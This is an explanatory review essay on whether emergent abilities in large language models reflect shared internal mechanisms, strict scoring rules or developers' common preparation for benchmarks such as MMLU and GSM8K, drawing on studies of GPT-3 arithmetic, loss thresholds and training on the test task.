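# Whether emergent capabilities in large models reflect shared mechanisms or shared benchmark pressure

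## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. As developers built bigger models, most measures of quality rose gradually, but scores on some tasks stayed very low until the models reached a certain size, then rose sharply. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. The pattern appeared in models that different companies had built separately. Those models may have learned the same internal way of solving a task, or they may share something shallower, such as the tests that all their developers were trying to pass.

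Addition is the standard example. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on 2,000 random three-digit addition problems and counted only exact answers as correct. The six smallest versions, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), all scored below 1%. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 8%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80%. OpenAI tested no sizes between those two, so the exact shape of the climb from 8% to 80% is unknown.

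Google's LaMDA models behaved much the same way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 and LaMDA on a mixed arithmetic test. Both families scored near zero across several orders of magnitude of computing power, then improved sharply, GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where blind guessing earns 25%, while the full version with 280 billion reached 60%.

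### What counts as emergent

Most later work uses Wei and colleagues' definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Each of these three parts is more complicated than it looks.

An ability counts as absent in a small model if the model scores no better than chance. Chance is about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and nearly zero when the model must write out a number. A flat score can hide progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, Wei and colleagues found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat.

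An ability counts as present in a large model if the model scores well above chance, which may still be far from mastery. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, when the model got 8% of the additions right.

Extrapolating from earlier results can mislead. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or its training objective was the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, though extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted no improvement.

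The definition leaves the cause open, and some researchers therefore think it is too weak. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favor a stricter standard from complexity science, under which an ability is convincingly emergent only when someone has found a simplified internal mechanism that explains it. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against that standard. The 2022 definition is still in use, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which also presents the objection about scoring. The looser definition is more useful for an inquiry into causes, because the stricter one requires a particular kind of cause.

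### How developers train and test the models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the main stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. A model can learn addition without anyone setting it as a task, because sums occur in the text and being able to add lowers the loss on the digits after an equals sign.

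Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and they often train it on preferences as well. In the usual version of preference training, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model toward answers with a high predicted rating while penalising drift from its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out this process mathematically. Some developers add reinforcement learning for reasoning. GPT-3's arithmetic results came from pretraining alone, with a few dozen worked examples in the prompt. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and it changes no parameters. Newer models go through more stages, and each gives developers another chance to prepare the model for a known test.

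Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the pretraining compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the main stage of training. A common approximation of compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations. No single measure captures scale fully, since DeepMind's Chinchilla used similar compute to Gopher but has a quarter of the parameters. A model's abilities also depend on more than scale. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suspect that better training data and differences in design explain the gap.

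Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, so regularly that developers use it to plan their spending. Ganguli and colleagues explain that performance on a single task can still jump suddenly because each task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. It can change quickly while the total loss barely moves, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Two recur throughout this subject. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, the test on which Gopher climbed from near chance to 60%. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and students collected its questions by hand from free online sources. The test set holds about 14,000 questions with four options each, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025). Zhao, Qin and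 colleagues point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that a good score requires both some knowledge of the subject and a tendency to answer in the required form. A model without that tendency can score near zero, far below the score from random guessing.

The other is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). A problem might ask how many pencils are left after someone buys three packs of eight and gives away five. The arithmetic is easy, but the model has to put several steps in the right order, and the largest models of 2021 did poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 96.4% in the figures that Berti and colleagues collect, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

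### Looking inside a model

Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model stores a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer changes the list. A representation is the pattern of numbers that encodes something, such as a word or a quantity. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the model can use a name from twenty words back when it processes the end of a sentence. Each layer also contains a small network, the MLP, that works on each position separately.

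A circuit is a set of such components, with the links between them, that together produce some behaviour. For example, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined small models that had learned to copy a repeated sequence. They found that copying required two heads, one that attended to the token just before the current one and another that picked out the item to copy.

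An attention head can have a suggestive pattern without causing the model's behaviour. Activation patching tests for causation by copying internal values from one run of a model into another and checking whether the behaviour changes. Baherwani and colleagues took copies of a model saved just before and just after it learned a task, and imposed the later copy's attention patterns on the earlier one. The earlier copy then gave the right answer a much higher probability, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were what it had lacked.

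A probe is a weaker tool, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's internal values. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave a model three-digit sums and trained probes to read the first digit of the answer it was about to give. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the values, did badly at every layer. This shows that the digit is not available in that simple form, but it may be present in another. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

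These tools let researchers ask whether two models share a mechanism, which can mean that they use the same algorithm or that they also implement it with the same components. Two models might both add numbers column by column, one with attention heads in an early layer and the other with MLPs in a late one. They would share the algorithm but not the components. Claiming that the components also match is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

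### The candidate explanations

The first possibility is that the scoring creates the jump. A rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden. Wei and colleagues raised this point themselves, and critics have since argued it much more forcefully.

Developers know the benchmarks, so they can also prepare for them by choosing suitable data and methods. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with only 1.3 billion parameters reached 81.5% on GSM8K after training on synthetic problems of the same kind. If several companies prepare this way, their scores will rise together whatever happens inside the models.

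Emergent capabilities may also reflect shared mechanisms. Predicting human text may favour certain procedures so strongly that training repeatedly produces them once models are large enough. On this account, a model's score rises because a new circuit has formed, and many models show the rise because the same procedure forms in all of them.

Models may also resemble each other because of common ancestry. Their developers train on the same web pages, reuse the same tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and train new models on the output of old ones. *TinyGSM* is also an example of this, since its training problems came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

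Finally, chance affects every training run. A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and developers of large models rarely do more than one run per size. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of one of Alibaba's small Qwen models, partly reset each copy, and trained it further on a mixture containing 10% MMLU training questions. The copies fell into two groups, one scoring near zero on MMLU and the other at 25% or above. A plot with one run per size can therefore show a leap even when the odds of success rise gradually.

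Several of these explanations can be true at once, partly because they answer different questions. One question is why the score jumps, which concerns models of different sizes within one family, and the other is why models from different families resemble each other. A company with a single family could see a jump and have nothing to compare it with, and two models could improve smoothly and still have the same circuits. Scoring and chance mainly help explain the jump. A harsh scoring rule can give several families the same jagged curve without making the models themselves alike. Common ancestry helps explain the likeness but not much about the timing, while shared preparation can help explain both.

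The shared-mechanism account requires evidence both that a new mechanism causes the jump within each model and that this mechanism is the same across models. Researchers could establish the first and still be wrong about the second, because different mechanisms can produce the same benchmark ability, as Zhao's monograph notes.

When two species share a trait, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor or developed it separately under similar pressures, which biologists call convergent evolution. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models come to represent numbers to the evolution of eyes in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus. The distinction is harder to draw for language models because their training text can act as either an ancestor or an environment. It acts as an ancestor if two models recall the same sum from the same web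 page, and as an environment if it contains so many sums that any learner predicts it better by working out how to add. Fu and colleagues count shared text and tokenizers as environment.

### Two models that learn to add

Suppose two companies build models A and B. Both models fail at three-digit addition when small and succeed when large. The test question is "What is 556 plus 497?" and the only accepted answer is 1053. We can't tell from the two scores what the models have in common, but there are at least three possibilities.

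The two models might share only the test format. In that case, both companies trained their models to answer such questions with a bare number, but each model adds in its own way. The models might instead share only training text and recall sums that appeared in it. Or they might share an algorithm, such as adding column by column and carrying the one. The table lists what a researcher should expect to see in each case.

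| Check | Only the test format | Only the training text | The same algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Both scores fall | Both fall where the new wording is rare in the text | Both mostly hold |
| Use numbers that seldom occur in text | Results depend on how each model adds | Both fall, largely on the same sums | Both hold |
| Compare wrong answers | No particular likeness once the format is right | The same sums go wrong | The same kinds of slip, such as a forgotten carry |
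| Retrain A without the shared material | A can still add but replies in the wrong form | A loses the sums it had recalled | A learns to add from other examples |
| Patch the values that encode one digit | A and B react differently | No separate digit step to alter | The matching digit of the answer changes in both |

These checks give mixed results on real models. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that accuracy in arithmetic closely follows how often the numbers involved occur in text, which supports the shared-text explanation. But OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, which is evidence against plain recall. They also saw the model make mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which looks more like a faulty calculation than a faulty memory. Their search covered only two ways of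 writing a sum, so it would have missed sums laid out in tables. A model can also do better on familiar numbers without having seen the exact sum.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers the more direct evidence for a common algorithm. Its researchers studied two sizes of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, which come from three developers. All four models added correctly at least 98.5% of the time and had separate internal pathways for different digit positions. Three of them read a number like 147 as a single token, so in those models the split into digits must arise internally. The researchers used models straight from pretraining, so later training on the test format cannot explain the pathways. Text shared across the models' pretraining data still could, and similar procedures do not show that the models' components correspond.

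A high score also does not guarantee that a model has learned a general procedure that others could share. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a smaller relative of one of those four models, on adding numbers of up to nine digits. The study used addition in the expectation that a model that did it well would have learned general rules, but found that Gemma-2-2b had not. Two models that agree on every three-digit sum may therefore still give different answers on longer ones.

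## Does the jump survive a change of scoring rule?

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on three-digit addition, an answer with one wrong digit scored zero, the same as a nonsense answer. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that strict scoring of this kind had created many of the reported jumps. They proposed that the models had been improving gradually and that the scoring hid the early gains.

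### How steady gains can look like a jump

The argument starts from the fact that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token equals (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so that probability is

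p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it climbs smoothly toward 1 as N grows. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The table works this out for answers of five tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Chance of a wholly correct answer (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
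| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

When a model family's per-token accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its test score rises by only 3 points. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 points, and going from 0.8 to 0.95 adds more than 40. On a graph, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply, although nothing unusual happened at any model size. The average number of wrong tokens falls in direct proportion to the gain in per-token accuracy, so it shows no such bend.

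Tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a one is likely to get more than one digit wrong. Still, the formula gives a rough reading of GPT-3's addition scores. If we treat each answer as three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The per-digit rate climbs much more gently than the original scores, but it is still steep in places. Doubling the size from 6.7 billion parameters roughly doubled it.

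Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single letter. The score on a question goes from 0 to 1 when the model gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. Zhao writes this as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a hidden score that rises continuously with scale, τ is the threshold it must pass, and A is the ability the benchmark measures. Each question flips abruptly under this rule, but a benchmark averages hundreds or thousands of questions, and that average jumps only if many of them flip at around the same scale.

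Small test sets make near-zero performance look flatter than it is. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 30% of the time answers about one question in 400 correctly, which is more than 200 times the success rate of random digits. On a test of 100 questions, it would still score zero almost four times out of five. With n questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1/n, so any ability below that level is likely to look like no ability.

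### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned relatives because outsiders could query them. Four sizes were available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models two worked examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scoring produced the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, and the improvement looked gradual. This metric counts the tokens one has to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. They also generated larger test sets, on which every model scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

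This is good evidence that the small models could do more than their scores suggested. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because there was no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, where GPT-3's original jump happened. Berti and colleagues also object that the graph showing small models above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, which visually shrinks a rise from under 10% to nearly 100%. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when asked to add 4237 and 5487, it is off by 7,000 but only one edit away from the correct 9724.

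The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that a real jump should appear under any sensible metric, while a jump created by scoring should appear only under certain ones. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the cases used either exact match or a metric that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

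The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since more jumps of every kind will appear under a common metric. Berti and colleagues also consider the emergence cutoff of 100 too strict and would accept scores between 20 and 100. Their example of a missed jump is four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which gives an emergence score of only 8.5. That is below even their looser cutoff of 20, so the measure seems poorly suited to jumps that follow modest growth.

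Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored Google's LaMDA on BIG-Bench tasks where it had shown a jump. They replaced the all-or-nothing rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar result when the researchers gave credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly.

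The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private at the time.

### Wei's replies

In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei answered that users often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 needs 38, and a reply of 37 doesn't help them. Any scheme of partial credit would also be somewhat arbitrary. This is a fair defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't explain what causes the jump. It matters to users when a model's arithmetic becomes reliable at a certain size, even if its accuracy on individual digits had been improving all along.

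Wei's point about prediction is stronger. A smooth substitute metric is valuable if it lets researchers forecast the jump from small models, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found hidden progress in small models, but it did not help them predict when the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford work does not explain how to tell which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

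Some jumps also remain under softer scoring. Wei's best example is transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve itself bends sharply. French-to-English translation is a weaker example, although Berti and colleagues include it among the jumps that remain under a continuous metric. That metric was BLEU, which scores a translation by the runs of words it shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU is itself sharp, since a translation with no run of four matching words can score zero whatever else it gets right.

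Other critics had attributed the jump to the logarithmic horizontal axis these graphs usually have, or to the small number of model sizes. Wei replotted one arithmetic result on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Wei conceded that the curve might look smooth if someone trained enough models in between, but no one could predict the rise from the flat stretch before it.

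On certain tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The p^L formula cannot produce that shape while p is rising. Averaging is a possible explanation. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Wu and Lo that sorted MMLU questions into ten levels of difficulty. As models grew, results on the hard questions first worsened and then improved, while results on the easy ones improved, dipped and improved again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the average stayed flat until both turned upward. An average can therefore stay flat while performance on the underlying questions changes, even without a strict scoring rule.

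### Ability plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of parameter count, which only partly measures scale. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. All used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and nearly the same design, so their losses were comparable.

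Models of different sizes but equal loss performed about equally well on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval, GSM8K and its Chinese translation), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

Du and colleagues use this to explain why an ability can depend on size even if loss falls smoothly. Suppose loss falls with the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, N₀ is a constant and α is positive. If an ability needs a loss below η, it needs at least N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. Smaller models will fail, even though the loss curve shows no break at that size.

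To answer the Stanford critique, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The bend near a loss of 2.2 remained under both. The Brier score improved somewhat before that point, but they argue that this early improvement means little. Lower Brier scores are better, and on four-option questions a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 counts as progress, and the models did not reach one until their loss fell below the threshold.

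They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. If the Stanford team divided the Brier score by the number of options, as the published values suggest, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks. The apparent steady improvement would mostly have been small models becoming less confident in wrong answers. This is a strong objection to that experiment, but it does not affect the arithmetic results, where the score counted correct digits.

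The evidence for the threshold is limited. The 28 smaller models in the study never did better than guessing on the four benchmarks, so the rise comes from checkpoints of three models, all trained on the same text by the same team. The only metric for the two sets of math problems was exact match. Du and colleagues also warn that losses on different training texts are not comparable, so the threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to another developer's models.

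Later work supports the idea of real thresholds but weakens the link to overall loss. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size or share of biographies, the models learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that threshold they learned the facts, and the transition appeared in the loss on the biographies, which is a continuous measure. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found among their Qwen copies also remained under continuous scoring.

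In another study that the survey describes, Elhady and others trained two copies of Meta's Llama 2 further, one on Basque alone and the other on Basque with 20% English. The two copies ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well, but the one trained with some English jumped eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. Du and colleagues held the training text fixed, so this finding is better read as a limit on their result than as the contradiction Berti and colleagues take it to be.

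OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* brought the idea back in November 2026, with figures for the average loss of the company's own models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Nobody had known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. These are a developer's observations, presented without the test curves that would show whether each ability appeared suddenly.

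Two models can have nearly the same pretraining loss and very different abilities. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in the same figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years must then have come from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models.

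### Can a smooth measure predict the jump?

Some members of the Stanford team later worked on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The proportion dropped to 40% when they compared the right answer with the other listed options, and it was lower still for accuracy.

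Accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 2% while that of a tempting wrong answer rises from 1% to 3%, the model picks the wrong one. Switching to the Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 argument that continuous metrics, including the Brier score, can make performance curves predictable.

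Researchers have since tried to forecast accuracy in two steps, first predicting the likelihood of the right answer from compute, then predicting the score from that likelihood. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2025 paper, notes that this method suits multiple-choice tests. A substitute for the likelihood is much less obvious when a model has to write an exact answer or a working program, which are the cases where p^L matters most.

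*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach, measuring how well models predict each token of an expert's solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps well. The paper combines these measurements to rank 18 models on hard tests that were not used to build the ranking. The ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Within training runs, the measures forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of earlier methods.

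That is progress toward what Wei asked for. But a forecast can have a low average error and still miss when a flat score starts to rise. Patel and colleagues also cite a finding by Lourie and others that only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably.

### From outputs to mechanisms

Rescoring can show whether a jump is present in a model's outputs or only in the score. For multi-digit arithmetic, much of the jump comes from the scoring rule. On other tasks, part of the jump remains after rescoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. The review adds that nobody yet knows which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

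A smooth curve does not rule out a sudden change inside the model. If a circuit for carrying formed abruptly, it would help only with sums that need a carry, so the average error per digit might fall gradually. A sharp bend under a continuous metric can also appear without a new way of calculating. For example, the probability of the correct answer could rise quickly just because the model had learned to reply with a bare number. Zhao therefore recommends changing the prompts and separating questions by difficulty as well as changing the metric, and also requires evidence about the mechanism.

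We also cannot tell from rescoring whether models A and B, from the addition example, add in the same way. Their scores could match under exact match, edit distance and loss, because p^L depends only on how often each digit is right and how long the answer is.

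## What happens when every model gets the same preparation for the test

Suppose a developer knows that customers will compare models by their MMLU scores. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training text will help raise its model's score, even if none of them comes from MMLU, because the model gets practice at that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination, where the test's own questions get into the training text. They regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare because a high score may only reflect practice. Practice could also affect the scale at which scores jump. To find out, they gave every model the same practice and retested them.

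### Newer models against older ones

The study covers 56 base models, which are released after pretraining without separate fine-tuning. They have 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them at November 2023 because, around then, developers' technical reports began to describe practices that could amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data (example requests with good answers) in pretraining. Google and Meta chose the mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing candidate mixtures on benchmarks.

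At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led the older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material for three passes. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems with solutions for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models had no detectable lead on either test. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and many that had scored no better than chance improved by ten points or more.

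A small lead could still have gone undetected. In a separate causal analysis, the researchers estimated the newer models' remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. Those figures are compatible with a real lead of five points on GSM8K, but not with the original lead of 19.

The result also held when the researchers moved the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024, and when they gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates. Thirty-six instruction-tuned and chat models followed the same pattern, though their initial gap was smaller. Among the base models, those trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and giving both groups the same fine-tuning removed that lead too.

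Results on harder tests were mixed. Newer models also led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MuSR, a test of reasoning over several steps, but both leads vanished after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed only 19% of the lead on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 33% on the most difficult problems in MATH, a set of competition-style problems. The researchers suspected that their practice material was a poor match, since MMLU Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options per question, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. That supports their suspicion, but newer models may also be a little better at hard problems.

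### Where the jump falls

To measure the lead and the jump together, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores, apart from a term for random error:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The point of emergence, c_e, is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. Below it, the max term is zero and an older model scores at chance, while above it, accuracy rises by α per unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one (not the number of parameters), so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.

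In this invented example, the test has four options, so r is 25%, and accuracy rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. All the models are older, so N is 0. The table shows their scores when c_e is 22 (10²² FLOPs) and after practice has lowered it to 21.

| Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy with c_e = 22 | Accuracy with c_e = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 25% | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 25% | 25% |
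| 10²² | 25% | 40% |
| 10²³ | 40% | 55% |
| 10²⁴ | 55% | 70% |

With practice, the model at 10²² FLOPs reaches a score that takes ten times the compute without it. At 10²³ FLOPs, a practised family would also lead an unpractised one by 15 points, so an earlier jump can look like a better model family.

In the real data, the researchers tested the older models at intervals during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is about 17 times less compute and the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

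They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against log C, with no flat stretch allowed. After the models were trained on the same 64,000 examples, the R², or share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Results on GSM8K were similar.

In the MMLU figures, the jump in scores moved to lower compute, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe emergence as gradually disappearing. Only two of the older models, the Pythias with 70 million and 160 million parameters, were trained with less compute than the new threshold. With so few points below it, a line through the scores could hardly show a bend.

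The original flat stretch is also weak evidence about the effect of size. All six of the older models with less than 10²² FLOPs belong to the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on a curated collection that probably held little practice for tests. Even Pythia 12B, at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Part of the original jump therefore reflected a change of model family. Pythia also shows the effect of practice most clearly. Before fine-tuning, larger Pythia models seemed to do no better on MMLU than smaller ones, but afterward their scores rose with compute along much the same line as those of Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

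### Knowing the answer and picking the letter

If practice explains the newer models' lead, then giving some older models the same practice should produce a similar lead. The researchers took the older models with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, fine-tuned a copy of each and compared the copies with the originals. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones, as one would expect if some newer models had not practised. The lead again disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups.

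The researchers then trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, it was right about 52% of the time on either test, barely better than chance.

They also changed the format of the questions. ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use cloze scoring. The model is given the question without the options, and the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer. On MMLU, the model is given four options labelled A to D and has to pick a letter. A model may assign "carbon dioxide" the highest probability when asked which gas plants absorb, and still fail in the MMLU format because it cannot connect that answer with the letter C. Small models are especially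 prone to choosing A whatever the question.

Under cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU, and fine-tuning on the MMLU practice material removed that lead. When the researchers scored MMLU by the cloze method, the newer models' lead was small and not statistically significant. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing much more. Memorised test questions are unlikely to be the main cause, since a model that had memorised ARC should have had some advantage under cloze scoring too.

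The jump also depended on the format, even with the same questions, models and metric. With cloze scoring, accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag had no flat stretch. In multiple-choice form, accuracy stayed near chance until somewhere between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs, then rose.

Changing the metric had much less effect. When the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, a sharp rise remained on MMLU and on the rewritten versions of ARC and HellaSwag. Du and colleagues had also found this on MMLU. For multiple-choice tests, the format explains more of the jump than the choice between accuracy and the Brier score.

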